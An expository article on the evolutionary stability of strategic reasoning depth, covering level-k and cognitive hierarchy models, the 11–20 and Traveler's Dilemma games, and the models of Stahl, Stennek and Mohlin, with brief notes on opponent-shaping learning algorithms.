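# Evolutionary stability of strategic sophistication and of deeper learning awareness

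## Levels of strategic reasoning and how selection acts on them

Strategic sophistication is skill at making choices when the outcome also depends on what other people choose. It has levels, since one player may guess what the others will do, while another also considers what the others expect, and so on. Economists have measured these levels in the laboratory since the mid-1990s. Computer scientists have since built learning algorithms that similarly account for the fact that the other player is also learning and will react to what they do.

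In evolutionary game theory, ways of reasoning that earn higher payoffs than their rivals spread, and those that earn lower payoffs die out. Mohlin (2009), in *Evolution of Theories of Mind in Strategic Interactions*, points out that selection need not keep favoring players who think one step further than the rest, because a more elaborate picture of other minds does not always raise a player's payoff.

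### Best responses and the 11–20 game

A best response is the choice that earns a player the most, given what the others do. In a Nash equilibrium, every player's choice is a best response to the others' choices, so nobody gains by changing only their own. Players need correct beliefs about one another to reach an equilibrium by reasoning alone, and people often fail to reach one in unfamiliar games.

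The level-k model does not require players to have correct beliefs about each other. A level-0 player follows a simple rule, often a random choice. Level 1 plays the best response to level 0, level 2 plays the best response to level 1, and so on. Each player above level 0 assumes that everyone else is exactly one level lower. There need not be any actual level-0 players, since level 0 can be just what level-1 players believe about others.

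*The 11–20 Money Request Game* (Arad and Rubinstein, 2012) introduces a game that makes the levels easy to see. Each of two players asks for a whole number of shekels between 11 and 20 and receives that amount. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other receives an extra 20. A player who doesn't think strategically asks for 20. A level-1 player expects the other to ask for 20 and so asks for 19, which would bring in 39. A level-2 player asks for 18, and in general a level-k player asks for 20 − k.

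No pair of fixed requests is an equilibrium, because at least one player would always rather change. In equilibrium, players mix requests in shares that make each request in the mix pay the same on average. Asking for 20 always pays 20. Asking for 19 pays an average of 19 plus 20 times the chance that the other player asks for 20, so the two requests pay the same when that chance is 5%. Repeating this calculation for successively lower requests gives the equilibrium column below. The observed shares come from 108 economics undergraduates in Tel Aviv who had not studied game theory, and the last column is calculated from those shares.

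| Request | Level | Equilibrium share | Observed share | Average payoff against the observed mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 5% | 6% | 20.0 |
| 19 | 1 | 10% | 12% | 20.2 |
| 18 | 2 | 15% | 30% | 20.4 |
| 17 | 3 | 20% | 32% | 23.0 |
| 16 | 4 | 25% | 6% | 22.4 |
| 15 | 5 | 25% | 1% | 16.2 |
| 11–14 | 6–9 | 0% | 13% | 11.0–14.2 |

The cognitive hierarchy, a variant by Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong, differs only in that each type plays the best response to the actual mix of all lower types. A level-3 player therefore takes into account some requests of 20 and 19 as well as 18. In this game, the two models predict the same requests at low levels but different ones at higher levels. When Arad and Rubinstein fitted the cognitive hierarchy to their data, a level-4 player asked for 17, just as a level-3 player did, because too few players below level 4 asked for 17 to make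 asking for 16 worthwhile.

### Other things that go by the name of depth

In the 11–20 game, depth is the number of best responses a player works out before making a single move. In repeated play with a partner who learns, depth is the number of beliefs nested inside one another, and psychologists call the underlying ability theory of mind. Suppose Ann and Bob play the game every day, and Ann has asked for 19 all week. She may reason that Bob has noticed, expects 19 again and will ask for 18, so she should ask for 17. Ann is tracking Bob's belief, which changes with each request she makes. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) describes a machine counterpart, in which an agent with a hidden role estimates how probable an observer thinks each possible role is, and revises the estimate after every action. Because the observer's view of the agent is private, the agent also has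 to estimate what the observer thinks the agent can see.

Levels can also be counted for learning algorithms, without beliefs of this kind. Such an algorithm adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, step by step towards higher payoffs. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, contrast two kinds of learner. A naive learner improves its own payoff while treating the other player as fixed. A learning-aware agent takes into account that the other player is also learning, and that its own behaviour affects how the other player's parameters change. Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022), in *COLA*, number the levels starting with the naive learner at order 0. An order-1 agent anticipates the update of a naive learner, and an order-2 agent anticipates the update of an order-1 agent.

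Foerster and colleagues discuss earlier work in which an agent predicts the other's next update and prepares the best reply to it, but does not try to influence that update. Their own agent chooses its behaviour partly for its effect on the update. This is opponent shaping, and an agent that does it, called a shaper, acts to steer the other player's learning towards outcomes that favour itself. A shaper need not have a definite order. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a later method, M-FOS, that steers opponents without any explicit model of them, so there are no nested steps of reasoning to count.

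The prisoner's dilemma shows how much these counts can differ. Each of the two players earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. In a single round, every level from 1 upwards defects, so a round-by-round analysis cannot identify a player's depth of reasoning, as Gill and Rosokha (2026) observe in *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games*. Two naive learners that play the game repeatedly also end up defecting, but in the experiments of Foerster and colleagues, two order-1 agents learned to cooperate by playing tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the other's last move. A ceiling on the levels that people reach in one-shot games is therefore weak evidence about the order that learning algorithms would reach under selection.

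### Growth, coexistence and drift

For selection to act on reasoning, players must pass it on. A type is an inherited or copied way of reasoning or learning. The standard description of how types spread is the replicator equation:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (fᵢ − f̄)

Here xᵢ is the share of type i in the population, fᵢ is the type's average payoff against the current population, and f̄ is the average payoff across the whole population. When a type earns more than f̄, its share grows at a rate proportional to both its current share and the difference between fᵢ and f̄.

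The copying can be biological, in which case payoff means surviving offspring. It can also be cultural, when people imitate whoever does well, or commercial, when a firm runs more copies of the trading program that made money and retires the others. The equation fits each case only roughly. Imitation is especially problematic because people can see a request of 17 but not the reasoning behind it. An imitator can therefore earn a level-3 payoff without any level-3 reasoning, and then not know how to play the next game. Mohlin's model avoids this problem by having each type play many games. Players cannot switch type between games, and a type grows according to its average earnings across all of them.

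A second tool tests whether a common type can hold its ground. Write u(A, B) for what A earns on meeting B. A is an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) if, for every alternative B, one of these holds:

- u(A, A) > u(B, A)
- u(A, A) = u(B, A) and u(A, B) > u(B, B)

While B is rare, nearly everyone meets A, so which type does better usually depends on the comparison in the first line. If the two types do equally well against A, it depends on how they do in the few meetings with B.

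In a population that plays the 11–20 game and contains only levels 0 and 3, level 0 asks for 20 and level 3 asks for 17. Asking for 17 is the best response to level 2, but there are no level-2 players here, so nobody undercuts an opponent by exactly one. Level 0 therefore earns 20 and level 3 earns 17, whatever the mix. Selection favours level 0 until level 3 is gone, and level 0 is an ESS against level 3.

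Now replace level 3 with level 1, and let x be its share. Level 0 still earns 20. Level 1 earns 39 against level 0 and 19 against its own kind, which averages 39 − 20x, and the replicator equation becomes

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(19 − 20x)

Level 1's share of the population, x, grows when it is below 0.95 and shrinks when it is above. The two types therefore coexist at 95% level 1 and 5% level 0, where both earn 20. Neither type is an ESS, since each does better than the other when it is rare.

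Neutral drift occurs in a different game, in which two people each choose one of two cafés. Both earn 3 if they meet at the first, 2 if they meet at the second, and nothing if they miss each other. Against a level-0 player who picks at random, the first café has the higher expected payoff, so a level-1 player goes there. A level-2 player expects this and goes there too. Levels 1 and 2 therefore both earn 3 whatever their shares of the population, so the right-hand side of the equation is zero and their shares change only by chance. Mohlin finds that every type above level 0 makes the same choice in coordination games of this kind generally. If the extra reasoning reduced level 2's payoff even slightly, selection would favour level 1.

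### How deep people go

According to Mohlin's summary of the earlier literature, experimenters commonly place most people at level 1 or 2 and very few at level 3 or above. The 11–20 game is a partial exception. Arad and Rubinstein's best-fitting model, which also allows for random errors, has 13% of players at level 1, 39% at level 2 and 43% at level 3. Few players went beyond level 3. Only one subject explained a request of 16 as fourth-level reasoning, and those who asked for less mostly described their choice as a guess. The cost of undercutting doesn't explain this drop, since 84% of players still stayed within levels 0 to 3 in another version where every request below 20 guaranteed the same 17 shekels.

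Players in other samples reasoned less deeply. Manning and Horton (2026), in *General Social Agents*, ran a version with the numbers 1 to 10 on an online panel, and the most common choice was 8, a level-2 request. Wang, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests*, inferred levels from written messages. In their study, 72 students in teams of two each sent their teammate one message arguing for a choice before seeing the teammate's message. On a cautious reading of the messages in the ordinary 11–20 game, 16 students were at level 0, 15 at level 1, 17 at level 2, nine at level 3 and two at level 4, with 13 unclassified.

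These numbers depend heavily on how level 0 is defined. Wang and colleagues also used a version with the amounts in a row of boxes, running from 19 on the left down to 11, then 20 at the right-hand end. The bonus goes to whoever picks the box just left of the other player's. If level 0 picks 20, then level 1 picks 11, and 19 is nine steps away, so the many people who choose 19 look like level-9 thinkers. But of the 31 players whom Wang and colleagues classed as level 0, only 12 suggested 20. Against the choices of those 31, the box marked 11 pays 18.7 on average, while the box marked 19 pays at least 19, which makes 19 the level-1 choice.

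The largest body of data points to shallow reasoning with considerable error. In *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2024) collected 93,460 decisions in 2,416 games with two choices per player. They scored theories on a scale where random guessing gets 0% and a neural network trained on the data gets 100%. Nash equilibrium scored 24%. Level-1 reasoning with noise and risk aversion scored 82%, and level 2 scored 96% when the amount of noise could vary from game to game. Letting the level vary too added one percentage point. This leaves little for higher levels to explain, though it does not show that everyone reasons at level 2.

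Experience raises people's level of reasoning somewhat. Gill and Rosokha had 394 students play 25 repeated prisoner's dilemmas, choosing one of ten listed strategies to use throughout each game. In the first and last games, the students also stated which strategies they expected others to choose. A level 0 player here picks a strategy at random. The share of students whose choices and beliefs fitted only level 2 rose from 20.1% to 32.7%, while the share that fitted only level 1 fell from 14.7% to 7.6%. Many others fitted both levels. Gill and Rosokha did not estimate any level above 2, so their figures do not show how rare level 3 is in repeated play.

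People may also show a low level of reasoning because they expect others to reason little. Someone able to take five steps has no reason to take more than two against opponents who take one. *Measuring Higher-Order Rationality with Belief Control* (Chen, Fong and Lin, 2023) controlled for these expectations by telling 293 subjects that they faced fully rational computer players. Subjects reasoned more deeply than they did against recorded human choices, and in the guessing games the share at the highest level the design could detect rose from 16% to 30%. Still, about 70% of subjects stayed below the third order across the two kinds of game in the study. Both beliefs and ability limit how deeply people reason, and selection acts only on the resulting choices.

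This is a puzzle because stopping early can cost money. A level-4 request earned an average of 22.4 shekels against the Tel Aviv students, more than levels 0, 1 or 2, yet hardly anyone reasoned that far. Under the replicator equation, levels 3 and 4 would have grown fastest in that population. Their lead would not last, since each request earns less as more players make it, and at the equilibrium mix levels 0 to 5 all earn 20. Repeated play might remove such differences, but Mohlin argues that people get little practice at some of life's most important choices, such as a career or a mate, so skill in unfamiliar games should matter for success. Evolution has nonetheless left people who reason to a shallow depth on average, and some who reason further than others. Dale Stahl showed in a 1993 model that smart players need not displace simple ones.

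## Why smart players do not displace simple ones in Stahl's model

Game theorists usually assume that players are extremely good reasoners. Evolution would justify this assumption if better reasoners always out-earned worse ones. Stahl (1991) built a model in *Evolution of Smart-n Players* to check whether they do, and concluded that they don't. This result is not obvious, because in a contest it may matter to be smarter than the opponent, whereas intelligence helps a person solving a problem alone by a fixed amount. According to *Coevolution of deception and preferences* (2020), this contrast is the source of a well-known explanation of human intelligence, in which social life drove its growth.

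In older evolutionary models, strategies become more or less common depending on their payoffs. If we interpret this as intelligent people switching to strategies with higher payoffs, then everyone has the same ability to switch, and selection never acts on that ability. Stahl instead made the ways of reasoning compete with each other.

### Simple players and smart-n players

For each strategy in the game, the population contains a simple type that always plays it. Stahl calls these players "dumb".

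Smart players are harder to specify. Stahl considered letting them all play an equilibrium, given what the simple players do. But a game can have several equilibria, and players cannot work out by reasoning alone which one the others will choose. Smart players could instead choose at random among the strategies that make sense, but a still smarter player could predict the mix and exploit it. Stahl therefore used a hierarchy, in which each level can predict the levels below.

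A smart-1 player knows the game, the share of simple players and what they play, but assumes nothing about anyone else. Given what the simple players do, the player keeps each strategy that would be a best response to some possible behaviour of the others and discards the rest. A smart-2 player also knows how many smart-1 players there are and what they will choose, and assumes that everyone else sticks to strategies that smart-1 players would keep. Higher levels continue in the same way. Depth is therefore the number of rounds of discarding, and each round adds information about one more level. No smart player can predict others at the same level or above.

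In symbols, smart-n players choose from a set Rₙ, which contains the best responses to every mix of play in Qₙ:

Qₙ = Σ sⱼpⱼ + (1 − Σ sⱼ) Δ(Rₙ₋₁)

The sums run over the levels j from 0 to n − 1. The share of level j in the population is sⱼ, and pⱼ describes how its members' choices divide among the strategies. Δ(Rₙ₋₁) is the set of all mixes of the strategies in Rₙ₋₁, and R₀ contains every strategy in the game. Each set Rₙ is contained in Rₙ₋₁ and may equal it. Stahl calls the members of Rₙ the n-level rationalizable strategies.

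Unlike level-k players, Stahl's smart players are always right about the levels below them, and at first this knowledge does not reduce their payoffs. Both advantages should make it easier for them to displace simple players.

If Rₙ contains one strategy, smart-n players use it. If it contains several, they choose among them using an inherited ranking, or "secondary preference", that is unrelated to payoffs. Smart-n players with different rankings count as different types, so selection can favour the rankings that happen to work well.

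The growth equation is a version of the replicator equation that moves one generation at a time:

[y(t + 1) − y(t)] / y(t) = v (f − f̄)

Here y is a type's share, f is its payoff, f̄ is the population's average payoff and v sets the speed of change. Stahl chose separate generations because a tiny change in the shares can add a strategy to one of the sets or remove it, and many smart players may then switch strategies at once. Continuous-time equations are poorly suited to such jumps.

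### A price war over four generations

Suppose shops meet in pairs and each charges a high, medium or low price. Each row of this table gives a shop's payoffs against a rival charging each price.

| Own price | Rival charges high | Rival charges medium | Rival charges low |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Medium | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| Low | 5 | 5 | 2 |

Medium always earns more than high, and it earns more than low exactly when over 25% of shops charge high.

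While simple high-price shops make up more than 25% of the population, smart-1 players know that medium is best whatever the others do. Below 25% they can't be sure, because the shops they know nothing about might also charge high. They therefore keep both medium and low as options and use their inherited ranking to choose between them. There are six possible rankings of the three prices but only two kinds of smart-1 player here, because only the order of medium and low matters. Smart-2 players know that no smart player ever charges high, so they can work out exactly how many shops charge high, and they switch from medium to low as soon as the share falls below 25%.

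In the first generation, 30% of shops are simple and charge high, 20% are simple and charge medium, and 20% are simple and charge low. Each of the two kinds of smart-1 player has 10%, as do the smart-2 players. All the smart players charge medium at this point. High earns 2.8 on average, medium 4.6 and low 4.4, while the population average is 4.02. With v set at 0.1, the simple high-price type shrinks by 12.2%, from 30% of the population to 26.3%. The same calculation for each type and generation gives these shares:

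| Type | Generation 1 | Generation 2 | Generation 3 | Generation 4 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, high | 30.0% | 26.3% | 22.9% | 20.1% | 0% |
| Simple, medium | 20.0% | 21.2% | 22.2% | 22.9% | 0% |
| Simple, low | 20.0% | 20.8% | 21.7% | 22.5% | 49.4% |
| Smart-1, ranks medium above low | 10.0% | 10.6% | 11.1% | 11.4% | 0% |
| Smart-1, ranks low above medium | 10.0% | 10.6% | 11.1% | 11.5% | 25.3% |
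| Smart-2 | 10.0% | 10.6% | 11.1% | 11.5% | 25.3% |

By the third generation, the high-price share has fallen below 25%. The smart-2 players and half of the smart-1 players switch to the low price, which now earns 3.68 against 3.60 for medium. From then on they act like the simple low-price shops and grow at the same rate, so the proportions among these three types stay fixed while the other types disappear.

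Flexibility helped Smart-2 players over the first two generations, when they grew by 10.9% and the simple low-price shops grew by 8.3%. After that, they gain no further advantage over a simple type that happened to be right from the start. The shops also all end up charging low and earning 2 each, when they would earn 6 each if all charged high.

### Why every level survives

Stahl first proves that the share of play going to any strategy that is not rationalizable falls to zero. A strategy is rationalizable if it survives repeated discarding of strategies that are never a best response to those that remain. In the price war, high is discarded first. Medium is then never a best response either, so only low is rationalizable. Strategies that are not rationalizable die out because another strategy eventually earns more, whatever the remaining players do. This happens even in a population with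 no smart players, though smart players speed it up.

The result depends on how types grow. *Ordinal Imitative Dynamics* (2019) credits John Nachbar, and later Larry Samuelson and Jianbo Zhang, with similar results for the replicator equation and related rules, in which strategies with higher payoffs grow faster. Under most rules that don't rely on imitation, strategies that always earn less than some alternative can survive. *Survival of dominated strategies under imitation dynamics* (2022) shows that they can also survive under imitation, if the rule gives rare or common strategies an advantage that makes up for their lower payoffs.

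When only one strategy is rationalizable, the simple players who use it survive alongside every smart level, and none of them takes over. Stahl sums this up as "being right is just as good as being smart". In his proof, all smart players settle on the surviving strategy after a finite time. This step fails in the price war, where smart-1 players who prefer medium never give it up, because there are too few simple shops to rule out that many others charge high. His conclusion still holds, because these players lose out to the shops charging low, and the smart-1 players who prefer low survive.

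Games with several rationalizable strategies work in much the same way, provided that the overall mix of play settles down. Stahl shows that it can then settle only on a Nash equilibrium, and at least one strategy in use belongs to every level's set Rₙ. At each level, the players who rank that strategy first keep using it. They grow as fast as the simple players who always use it, because growth depends only on payoffs and not on how players came to use a strategy. Since every level contains some of these players, no level can fall to zero.

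Even if play never settles, simple players do not die out as long as there is a highest level of smartness. Suppose they were dying out. Smart-1 players' only advantage is what they know about simple players, which becomes useless as simple players disappear. Each smart-1 player would end up choosing the same favourite strategy every time, just like a simple player, and so would die out too. Smart-2 players would then have nobody below them to predict, and the same would happen to them. The same reasoning applies at each level up to the top, so everyone would die out, which is impossible because the shares have to add up to 100%. This shows only that the simple players' share keeps returning above some positive level, and it could still become small in between.

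Stahl justifies having a highest level by the cost of maintaining intelligence. He supposes that this cost rises with each level and approaches the largest payoff in the game, which is 8 in the price war. At a high enough level, the cost uses up nearly all of that payoff, and types beyond that level become rarer in every generation. Once every shop in the price war charges low, simple shops earn 2 and smart ones earn 2 minus the cost of their reasoning, so any cost, however small, would eventually eliminate the smart players.

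### Play that never settles

One level can do permanently better than the others only if play keeps changing. This can happen in games like rock-paper-scissors, where a strategy that becomes common gives an advantage to the one that beats it. Stahl left two questions open about such cases.

Stahl could not rule out that a smart level would die out through repeated mistakes. Smart players know which strategies could be best, but not which one is best. When a new strategy enters this set, many of them may switch to it at once because of their inherited rankings, and that strategy may then earn less than average. These sudden switches can also upset an equilibrium that is stable without smart players. Stahl proves that if each player would strictly lose by leaving an equilibrium, play that starts close enough still returns to it. But the region that is close enough may be much smaller when smart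 players are present, because a sudden switch can carry play outside it.

If there were no highest level, the population could keep moving to higher levels, so that each level eventually became rare. In the limit, an unboundedly smart type would take over, which would vindicate the traditional assumption about players. But play would still never settle, so game theorists could not use the result to predict an equilibrium.

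Later research is mixed on whether deeper reasoning helps play settle. Nax and Newton (2022), in *Deep and shallow thinking in the long run*, mention several studies of how level-2 players can help when play otherwise fails to reach a mixed equilibrium. They also give an example in which deeper reasoning can keep play from settling. Alice and Bob want to choose the same one of two options but currently choose different ones, and in each round each may or may not get a chance to switch. If both respond to the other's last choice, sooner or later only one of them gets the chance, and that player switches to match the other. If both reason one step further, Alice stays put because she expects Bob to switch to her option, and Bob does the same. They can keep choosing different options indefinitely.

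Occasional errors keep the pair from staying stuck. When Nax and Newton allow for errors that are rarer the more payoff they lose, both players in the long run mostly choose the option that is better against someone equally likely to pick either. This holds for any mixture of levels, even if the levels change over time. Differences in depth can therefore change short-run behaviour a great deal without changing long-run behaviour.

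### Assuming that others are rational

Stahl's smart players know the make-up of the population below them. *The Survival Value of Assuming Others to be Rational* (Stennek, 2000) studies players who instead make assumptions about others. As Mohlin describes the model, a type-1 player never chooses a strictly dominated strategy, which is one that earns less than some particular alternative whatever the other player does. A type-2 player assumes that everyone else is type 1, and so also avoids strategies that become dominated once the others' dominated strategies are eliminated. Depth is the number of rounds of elimination, as in Stahl's model, but a player's assumption about others can be badly wrong.

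Stennek finds that this kind of rationality survives if and only if it obeys what he calls the attraction principle. Under this principle, a player who eliminates a dominated strategy must move the probability of playing it only to strategies that dominate it, and leave the probabilities of all other strategies unchanged.

In the price war, suppose a shop picks each of the three prices a third of the time while all its rivals charge high. It earns 6.33 on average. Medium dominates high, so a more rational shop stops charging high. If it moves those choices to medium, its average rises to 7. If it moves them to low, which is also a reasonable price in this game but does not dominate high, its average falls to 6, less than it earned before it started to reason.

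Assuming that others are rational can also lower a player's payoff while they are not. In the same market, a type-2 shop expects nobody to charge high and so charges low, which earns only 5. Its assumption becomes more accurate as high-price shops become rarer, and it only has to last until then to survive. Stennek's condition thus shows that a logically correct extra step of reasoning can reduce a player's payoff, even when nothing is deducted for the reasoning itself.

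### The objection that the game never changes

In Stahl's model, everyone plays the same game in every generation. Stahl himself raised this as an objection, and accepted that smart players would probably do better if each generation faced games drawn from a varied collection. A simple type that always picks the first strategy, for example, would do badly in many of them.

He replied that the comparison would be unfair. Simple animals can tell different objects apart and respond to each in a fixed way, so simple players should be able to tell games apart too. With M strategies and N games, there are Mᴺ possible simple types, each with a fixed response to every game. One of these types makes the right choice in every game, so it would do as well as any smart player.

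This does not work for an infinite collection of games, but Stahl suggests that sorting games into a few classes might be enough. Two-strategy games may need only three classes: those where the first strategy is dominant, those where the second is, and the rest. Even if smart players drove out all the simple ones, smart-1 players would take their place. With no simple players left to know about, smart-1 players would choose by inherited ranking alone, and higher levels would have no lasting advantage over them.

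The reply depends heavily on the right type being present from the start. The growth equation can make an existing type more common but cannot create a new one, and Stahl considers only populations that begin with every type up to the highest level. If the price war had started without simple low-price shops, all the simple players would have died out. With three strategies and ten games, a population would need 59,049 simple types to cover every possibility. Natural selection could plausibly supply the right response to a situation that recurs for thousands of generations, but it is unlikely to do so for a new one. *The Evolution of Strategic Sophistication* (Robalino and Robson, 2014) shows that a steady supply of new situations can reverse Stahl's result, even when sophistication lowers fitness by a small fixed amount.

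The objection applies equally to the version published in a journal two years later, *Evolution of Smartn Players* (Stahl, 1993). Mohlin's summary describes the same simple types, shrinking sets and inherited rankings. In that summary, though, smart players believe that everyone else is at a lower level, while in the 1991 paper they can allow for others at their own level or above.

Mohlin criticises both Stahl and Stennek for using a fixed game, which prevents their models from explaining how people behave in unfamiliar games. He also objects to the inherited rankings. A smart-1 player who charges low because of a ranking is not choosing the best response to any belief about the other shops. When selection favours such a player, it is hard to tell whether the reason is the player's understanding of other people or a lucky preference. The level-k and cognitive hierarchy models avoid this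 problem because they have no inherited rankings.

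## Coexistence of reasoning levels in level-k populations

Without inherited rankings, one level can outgrow another only because of how its members reason. Mohlin made the levels compete directly. His 2009 working paper mostly uses the cognitive hierarchy, while the published version, *Evolution of theories of mind* (Mohlin, 2012), uses the plain level-k model. In both versions, lower levels can persist alongside higher ones. A player's level is again the number of best-response steps they take, starting from random choice at level 0. The results below assume that players cannot observe their opponents' levels.

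### Turning levels into strategies

Mohlin derives a "cognitive game" from an ordinary game. The strategies in the cognitive game are reasoning levels, and each level's payoff against another is what its choice in the ordinary game earns against the other level's choice.

Take the Hawk-Dove game, in which two animals find food worth 2. A hawk fights for it and a dove gives way. A hawk takes everything from a dove, two doves get 1 each, and two hawks injure each other and end up with −2 each on average. Against an opponent who picks at random, a dove averages 0.5 and a hawk 0, so level 1 plays dove. Level 2 expects a dove and plays hawk. Each row of the cognitive game shows what one level earns:

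| | Against level 0 | Against level 1 | Against level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 0 (random) | 0.25 | 1.5 | −1 |
| Level 1 (dove) | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Level 2 (hawk) | 0 | 2 | −2 |

When all players reason at the same level, a rare player at another level can earn more than they do. A rare level-2 player earns 2 among level-1 players, who earn 1, and a rare level-1 player earns 0 among level-2 players, who lose 2. Mohlin proves that no single-level population is stable in any two-choice game of this kind. If every level is present at the start, the population always moves to a mix of levels in which the share of players choosing hawk equals its equilibrium value, which is one third here.

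At that share, hawks and doves both earn 0.67, and selection stops. Many mixes of levels produce this share, such as two-thirds level 1 and one-third level 2, or half level 1, a third level 0 and a sixth level 2. A mix of two-thirds level 101 and one-third level 100 also produces it, because in the level-k model every odd level plays dove and every even level above 0 plays hawk. The game therefore explains why people differ in depth of reasoning, but not why most people reason at low levels.

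Mohlin suggests that the cost of reasoning helps explain this, though he left costs out of his formal model because any particular figure would be arbitrary. In this example, even a very small cost that rises with each level would eliminate everyone above level 1, because level-0 players already play hawk without bearing that cost.

Level-0 players survive in this game because neither choice always earns less than the other. When Mohlin added a third choice that always earns less than the other two, level-0 players picked it a third of the time and died out. With levels up to 3, the population then ends up with either two-thirds at level 1 or one-third at level 2, depending on the starting shares.

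Coordination games, such as the choice between two cafés, put even less pressure on depth, since selection there eliminates only level 0.

### Games that reward one more step

Mohlin also modeled the idea that social competition drove the growth of human intelligence. He based the model on two chimpanzees, Belle and Rock, who tried to outwit each other over hidden food. In what he calls a Machiavellian game, the choices are ordered from the most naive to the most cunning. The best response to any choice is a more cunning one, except that the most cunning choice is the best response to itself. A player's payoff has a single peak at the best response, so a player can be too cunning for a given opponent.

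His main example is the Traveler's Dilemma, which the economist Kaushik Basu devised in 1994. As Scientific American's *The Traveler's Dilemma* tells the story, an airline has damaged identical antiques belonging to two travellers, and each must claim a whole number of dollars from 2 to 100. If the claims match, both receive that amount. Otherwise both receive the lower amount, plus $2 for the traveller who claimed less and minus $2 for the one who claimed more. In general, with claims from a to b and a reward R greater than 1, a player receives:

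- their own claim plus R, if it is the lower one
- their own claim, if the two are equal
- the other player's claim minus R, if their own is the higher one

The best response to any claim above the minimum is to undercut it by one. Against a random opponent, raising a claim from s to s + 1 changes the expected payoff by (b − 2R − s)/(b − a + 1). In Basu's version, this change is positive for s up to 95 and zero at s = 96, so claims of 96 and 97 are equally good. Mohlin overlooks such ties and uses the lower claim. Level 1 therefore claims 96, level 2 claims 95, and so on until level 95 claims 2, which is the only equilibrium claim.

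Suppose the population contains levels 1 to 3 and nearly everyone is at level 1. Level-1 players earn $96 from each other. Level-2 players earn $97 from them, while level-3 players undercut too far and earn $96, so level 2 spreads. Once level 2 is common, its members earn $95 from each other and level-3 players earn $96 from them, so level 3 takes over. Everyone then earns $94, $2 less than when all were at level 1. If the population had contained levels 1 to 95, everyone would have ended up with $2.

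Mohlin proves that in every Machiavellian game, only levels at or above a threshold survive. The threshold is the number of best responses needed to get from random choice to the equilibrium. In the cognitive hierarchy, each level differs from the one below only in knowing about that lower level, so the highest level's choice is always at least as cunning as any other's. No other level's choice earns more, so the highest level's share of the population keeps growing. If the highest level present is below the threshold, it takes over the whole population.

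Selection stops favoring higher levels at the threshold. In the Traveler's Dilemma, levels 95 and 500 both claim $2 and earn the same, so their shares change only by drift. The threshold depends on the payoffs. For the Traveler's Dilemma it is b − a − 2R + 1, or 1 if the formula gives less than 1, so raising the reward R from $2 to $40 would lower it from 95 to 19. In the prisoner's dilemma it is 1.

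In Basu's version, equilibrium players, who always claim 2 without reasoning about anyone, could spread only after claims had fallen to 4 or less. Among players claiming 94, an equilibrium player would earn only $4. Mohlin shows that equilibrium players can be kept from spreading in this way while the highest level of reasoning in the population is low enough.

Monica Capra and colleagues ran the game with claims from 80 to 200 cents. The average claim was 180 cents when the reward was 5 cents and 120 cents when it was 80 cents. With practice, claims fell towards 80 when the reward was large but rose towards 200 when it was small. Under Mohlin's formula, the threshold is level 111 for the 5-cent reward and level 1 for the 80-cent reward, so people approached the equilibrium when reaching it took one step of reasoning. But the rise in claims under the small reward contradicts the idea that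 experience always pushes people to undercut further. The experiment also concerns learning within one game, whereas Mohlin's types never change how they reason.

### A game in which most players stop reasoning

The equilibrium of the Traveler's Dilemma is also the only choice left after players repeatedly discard dominated ones. Deeper reasoning does not win in every game with this property. Mohlin's counterexample has three choices, X, Y and Z:

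| Own choice | Other plays X | Other plays Y | Other plays Z | Average against level 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1.67 |
| Y | 8 | 0 | 0 | 2.67 |
| Z | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.33 |

Choosing Y a quarter of the time and Z otherwise earns more than X, whatever the other player does. Once X is ruled out, Z always earns more than Y, so the only equilibrium is for both players to choose Z.

Level-1 players pick Y, which does best against random choice. Consider a population with only levels 0 and 1. Two differences in payoff determine what happens:

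- A = 5/3 − 0 = 5/3. This is how much more a level-0 player earns than a level-1 player when the opponent is at level 1. Two level-1 players both pick Y and get nothing.
- B = 8/3 − 20/9 = 4/9. This is how much more a level-1 player earns than a level-0 player when the opponent is at level 0.

If x is the share of level-0 players, they earn A(1 − x) − Bx more than level-1 players. This difference is positive when x is below A/(A + B) = 15/19, or about 79%, and negative above it, so the population settles at that share, where everyone earns 2.11. Players still choose X 26% of the time, even though it is dominated, because selection acts on whole ways of reasoning, and level 0 uses X as part of a mix that earns as much as level 1 does.

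A level-2 player could do better in this population by choosing Z, which earns 2.47. In the cognitive hierarchy, level-2 players know the ratio of level 0 to level 1, and they choose Z if there are fewer than nine level-0 players for each level-1 player. (Mohlin's proof gives three, which does not match his payoffs.) At first they choose Z and multiply, but this hurts level 1 more than level 0, so the ratio eventually passes nine to one. Level-2 players ignore others at their own level, so they now expect to meet almost only level-0 players, who choose at random, and they switch to Y. By then they are numerous and earn nothing from each other, while level-0 players average 5/3 against them. Level 0 recovers until it again makes up 79% of the population, with level 2 at 12% or more and level 1 at 9% or less. Correcting Mohlin's figure rules out some of the mixes he lists as stable but does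 not change the level-0 share.

Level 0 survives because the most sophisticated players ignore how many others reason at their own level. Mohlin also considered a highest level whose players know the share of every level in the population, including their own. Play then reached an equilibrium in every game, and in this game levels 0 and 1 died out. He doubts that such players would evolve, because their reasoning would be demanding and evolution moves in small steps.

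This is also the only result that Mohlin says does not carry over to the level-k model. In that model, level-2 players always expect a level-1 opponent, so they always choose Z, which earns more than random choice against any opponent. Because of this mistaken belief, they and the levels above them take over, and everyone ends up earning 1 instead of 2.11.

### Several games at once

The types in Mohlin's model play many games, but he analyses each game separately. He then argues that a mixture of games could plausibly produce a varied population in which most people reason at fairly low levels.

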